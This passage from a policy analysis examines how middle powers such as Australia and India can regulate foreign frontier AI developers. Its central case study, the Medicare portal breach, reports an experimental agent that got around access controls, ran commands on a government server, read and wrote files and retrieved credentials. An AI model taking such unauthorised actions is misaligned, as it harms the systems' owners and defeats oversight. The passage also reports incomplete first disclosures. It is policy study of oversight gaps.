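Researchers disagree about whether a developer can comply with one market's rules only in that market, and Schwab and colleagues set out both positions. Christoph (2026) argues that the EU's data protection law spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that stored and processed personal data, and then had no reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can stay the same everywhere while the accompanying documents differ. A developer can give European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum.

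Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Customising a model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the code end up following it worldwide. Christoph partly agrees, making an exception for frontier models, where a rule may eventually require changes to the model. But he thinks the EU could influence developers' practice only if it specified those changes early enough.

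Much of the disagreement goes away if one takes the duties separately:

| Duty | Can the developer confine it to one market? |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents to a regulator | Yes, by reporting only where the law requires it |
| Filtering requests and answers | Yes, by applying the filter according to the user's location |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Not the testing itself, but it can keep the results from other governments |
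| Removing an ability through training | Only by maintaining two models |
| Protecting model weights from theft | No |

The entries are inferences from how the models work. They support Iradukunda's view on training and security, and Christoph's on information. Iradukunda's view is less convincing for safeguards that run outside the model, such as the classifiers on Anthropic's servers, because a company could easily switch them off for some countries.

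A middle power can benefit from European safety rules without passing any of its own, but it will not automatically receive the reports that European regulators get. OpenAI notified the EU when its agents attacked Hugging Face. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Australian politicians the company had been trying to set a standard for its "voluntary actions" when it decided how to tell them about a breach.

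### What the US government has done about foreign technology rules

The third premise is the weakest. President Trump has treated foreign taxes and rules on American technology companies as trade barriers since he returned to office:

- In February 2025 he signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations his administration considered unfair.
- In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later.
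- In August he threatened countries that kept digital taxes or digital market rules with higher tariffs and limits on their access to American chips.
- In December, after the EU fined the social network X €120 million, the US trade representative named European companies that could face restrictions in return. Mistral was one of them. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners and researchers from entering the country.
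- In February 2026 the trade representative said that new investigations of trading partners could cover discrimination against American technology companies.

India has already made concessions. It abolished its 6 percent tax on online advertising in April 2025, during trade talks with Washington. In a joint trade statement in February 2026, the two governments agreed to address burdensome digital trade practices, a phrase that an American negotiator could apply to an AI law.

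These disputes concerned taxes, competition and online speech, not safety tests for frontier models, so they are only indirect evidence of how the US government would respond to an AI safety law. Retaliation has also not always worked. Britain kept its digital services tax through its 2025 trade deal, and the EU has gone on to enforce its AI Act against American developers. A duty that the companies accept is also less likely to provoke the US government. For example, Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory incident reporting in Australia.

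*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes middle powers as structurally constrained because foreign companies hold most of the private power they face. It recommends that the EU work with them on a common approach. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, which is relevant to its advice that the EU aim for only moderate state control. Still, a common approach would make it harder to retaliate against a single country.

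### The Medicare portal breach

A 2026 case in Australia shows what a government can do when it has no law on frontier developers. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model was supposed to use published statistics.

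The agent first tried and failed to get around access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the national health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent read anyone's medical records.

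Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the times of many of the later events from emails and messages tabled in parliament:

| Date in Canberra | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public inbox for reporting security flaws |
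| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know by this date |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 6 October | Kwon answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

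The discovery date comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, which also gives the usual figure of 84 days between the breach and the email. That figure counts from the American date to the Australian one, so the true interval was about 83 days.

OpenAI's first account was also wrong on at least one point. The company wrote in the email that it had no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but in its public statement on 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Officials who relied on the email might have left stolen passwords in use.

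At the hearing, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over US$500,000 a day to search its records back to November 2025 for more. No government could have done this search itself, and Australia had no way to check it.

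### Which Australian laws applied

Australia had no general law on AI and relied on what Webb and colleagues call a "patchwork" of privacy, consumer, corporate and other laws. The government had planned ten mandatory guardrails for AI but abandoned them in 2025, according to Region (2026).

The most relevant law was section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, which prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains that the offence can cover conduct abroad that causes harm in Australia. The difficulty is proving that a person or company intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer at Sutton Laurence King, pointed out in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that an AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't hold the intent. OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia*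 (2026) that its models had accessed the websites in ways they were not authorised to, but that is not an admission of intent.

Australian law lets a prosecutor prove a company's intention from a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated an offence. Evidence that OpenAI staff had ignored earlier escapes might help such a case, but it would be in California. The offence also requires the data to be restricted. In Victoria, OpenAI's agents queried a health reporting system with an access key that someone had left exposed, and the company says it is unclear how much of the system's information was meant to be accessible.

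Another section of the code, on unauthorised modification of data, might apply to the files the agent wrote, but it raises the same problem of intent. The Privacy Act is even less useful. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, written about the July incidents, notes that the act requires organisations to protect the personal information they hold. In the Medicare case that duty would fall on Services Australia, the victim. The act also lets individuals sue over serious invasions of privacy, but nobody appears to have lost any private information.

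No court tested any of this. Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences". In November, the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The police could have sought evidence through Australia's mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, but only as part of a criminal matter and with American cooperation.

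The government could close its own portal and review its own systems, but it could not order OpenAI to hand over logs, let Australian testers examine the model or stop the training run. A parliamentary committee can summon a witness, but it can't enforce the summons in San Francisco. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI cooperated because it wanted Australian customers, data centres and goodwill, so market access gave Australia leverage even without a law behind it. The company apologised and provided a good deal of information, but it chose when to do so.

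### What a reporting duty would have changed

Of the usual count of 84 days, 54 passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. A duty to report what it knew could have saved at most the other 30. The estimates below assume that each rule had been in force in Australia and that the company obeyed it:

| Rule | Who reports | Likely date of first report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | OpenAI, voluntarily | 10 September | 84 |
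| Six hours, on the victim, as in India | Services Australia | 11 September | 85 |
| Six hours, on the developer | OpenAI | About 12 August | 55 |
| Five days, as for a serious cybersecurity breach in the EU's code | OpenAI | About 16 August, if the breach counted as serious | 59 |
| Live monitoring, with notice in 48 hours | OpenAI | About 20 June | 2 |

India's six-hour reporting rule would have made Services Australia tell the national cyber agency four days sooner, but it would not have revealed the breach to anyone. Applying the same deadline to the developer instead would have gained about four weeks.

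The European rule might not have applied, because the agent took no personal records and disrupted no important service. Albanese called the direct implications minor. A definition based on severe harm can miss an agent that breaks into a government server but finds little of value. An Australian rule would work better if unauthorised access were enough to require a report. Those reports would also need to go to an Australian body, because European reports go to the AI Office.

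The last row of the table depends on a duty to monitor the agents during training. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now does this in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said the company had told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of one later case, so it doesn't prove that the alarm would have caught the June breach. But a duty to monitor training is the only measure in the table that could have removed most of the delay.

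### The powers Australia plans to take

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies. The third recommendation is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations themselves create no duty and set no start date.

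Ministers promised more than the review asked for, including a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. They are also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a developer's model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This would address the gap in section 478.1, because a prosecutor could show that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate without proving that it wanted the model to break in. Since 2024, Australia has had a similar offence for companies whose staff bribe foreign officials. An AI bill is due in 2027.

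The parliamentary committee's final report contains 46 recommendations, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The committee wants evaluators embedded in frontier laboratories. It suggests that companies training abroad could meet this requirement through the network of AI safety institutes, so Australia would not need its own staff in each American office. The network has no power over developers, and its members would first have to agree to share their findings with Australia.

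The committee would also stop regulators from using a company's compulsory incident reports to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently. This would remove a reason to hide incidents. Parliament should ensure that the protection does not cover a company that reports three months late.

Even Britain has no comparable powers yet. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no "power to stop".

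### Grok and other restricted services

A government that can't enforce its rules against a developer abroad can still restrict the developer's service. In early January 2026, users of X were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. India did not block it. Its IT ministry had written to X on 2 January, giving the company 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images and warning that it could lose its legal protection for users' posts.

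These cases and two earlier ones had different results:

| Case | Restriction | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 | Unavailable for four weeks | Added privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training |
| South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025 | No new downloads for ten weeks | Revised its privacy policy and let users keep their prompts out of training |
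| Indonesia and Grok, 2026 | Blocked for about three weeks | Restricted image editing and gave the government written commitments |
| Malaysia and Grok, 2026 | Blocked for 12 days | Restricted image editing |
| India and Grok, 2026 | Warning only | Blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to Indian officials |

X limited image generation on its platform to paying users on 9 January, the day before the first block. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs on X to put real people in revealing clothes, for any user anywhere. It also said it would stop Grok from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general had opened investigations that week, so the changes can't be attributed to the two Asian governments alone.

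The response fits both sides of the argument about separate versions, because X applied one restriction worldwide and another according to the user's location. Both restricted the service, and there is no public evidence that xAI retrained the model. Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in many of the tests they ran in mid and late January.

Indonesia and Malaysia could block Grok without much disruption because their citizens had plenty of other chatbots. India would find it much harder to block a model that its IT companies had built into their clients' systems. A block would have done nothing about the Medicare breach, because the model responsible had no users in Australia or anywhere else.

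### Comparing the levers

The table ranks five levers on each measure, with 1 as the best. The ranks are judgements and would change with the country and the model.

| Lever | Speed | Low cost to the country's own users | Effect on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking the service | 1 (days) | 5 | 3 |
| Government procurement | 2 (weeks to months) | 3 | 4 |
| Liability of local deployers | 3 (months to years) | 4 | 5 |
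| Fines | 4 (often years) | 1 | 2 |
| Licences for data centres | 5 (years) | 2 | 1, but only for models trained there |

Fines do almost no harm to local users unless the company leaves, but they are slow. The EU opened its case against X in December 2023 and imposed the fine two years later. A fine will influence a model most when the regulator can also order a specific correction and the company has local revenue to lose. A penalty as small as South Korea's would have much less influence.

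Governments can apply pressure quickly through procurement, because a ministry can immediately refuse to sign a contract. The public services that wanted the model then have to go without it. A developer will often supply documents or agree to tests to win a government contract, but is unlikely to retrain a model for one.

In many countries, local deployers can already be held liable. Mallesons' *Agentic AI rogue agents real liability* says that organisations in Australia will in many cases be liable for what their AI agents do under consumer, contract, privacy and negligence law. This makes a deployer such as a bank more careful about what it lets an agent access. It affects the developer only when enough customers demand changes or refuse to buy. If nobody in the country deployed the agent, as in the Medicare breach, there is no local deployer to sue.

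Licences for data centres are the only option here that could give a middle power some of the authority over training that a home state has. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October the Australian committee advised making early access to new models for security agencies a condition of letting companies train them in the country. The Australian government wants developers to train there partly because it expects to gain "access and influence". But a developer that dislikes the conditions can train elsewhere, such as in Texas. Australia's expectations for data centres, published in March 2026, were also guidance rather than law.

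India may be better placed to use licences, since American companies are already investing heavily in data centres there. Companies can't move a finished data centre, so the government will have more leverage over existing sites than over planned ones. It should still announce the conditions early, because companies that fear new demands after construction will build less. A modest condition would require any developer using a site for a very large training run to accept Indian incident reporting rules for that run.

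A fine is the most useful of the five for a breach like the one in Australia, where the model was in training abroad and had no local users. Australia could require developers to monitor their agents during training and report any unauthorised access to Australian systems, and could fine them for each day a report is late. OpenAI has said it would accept mandatory reporting, which would cost little compared with what it already spends on searching its records. Such a law would still depend on developers' honesty about incidents that victims do not notice, unless evaluators inside the companies could check their logs.
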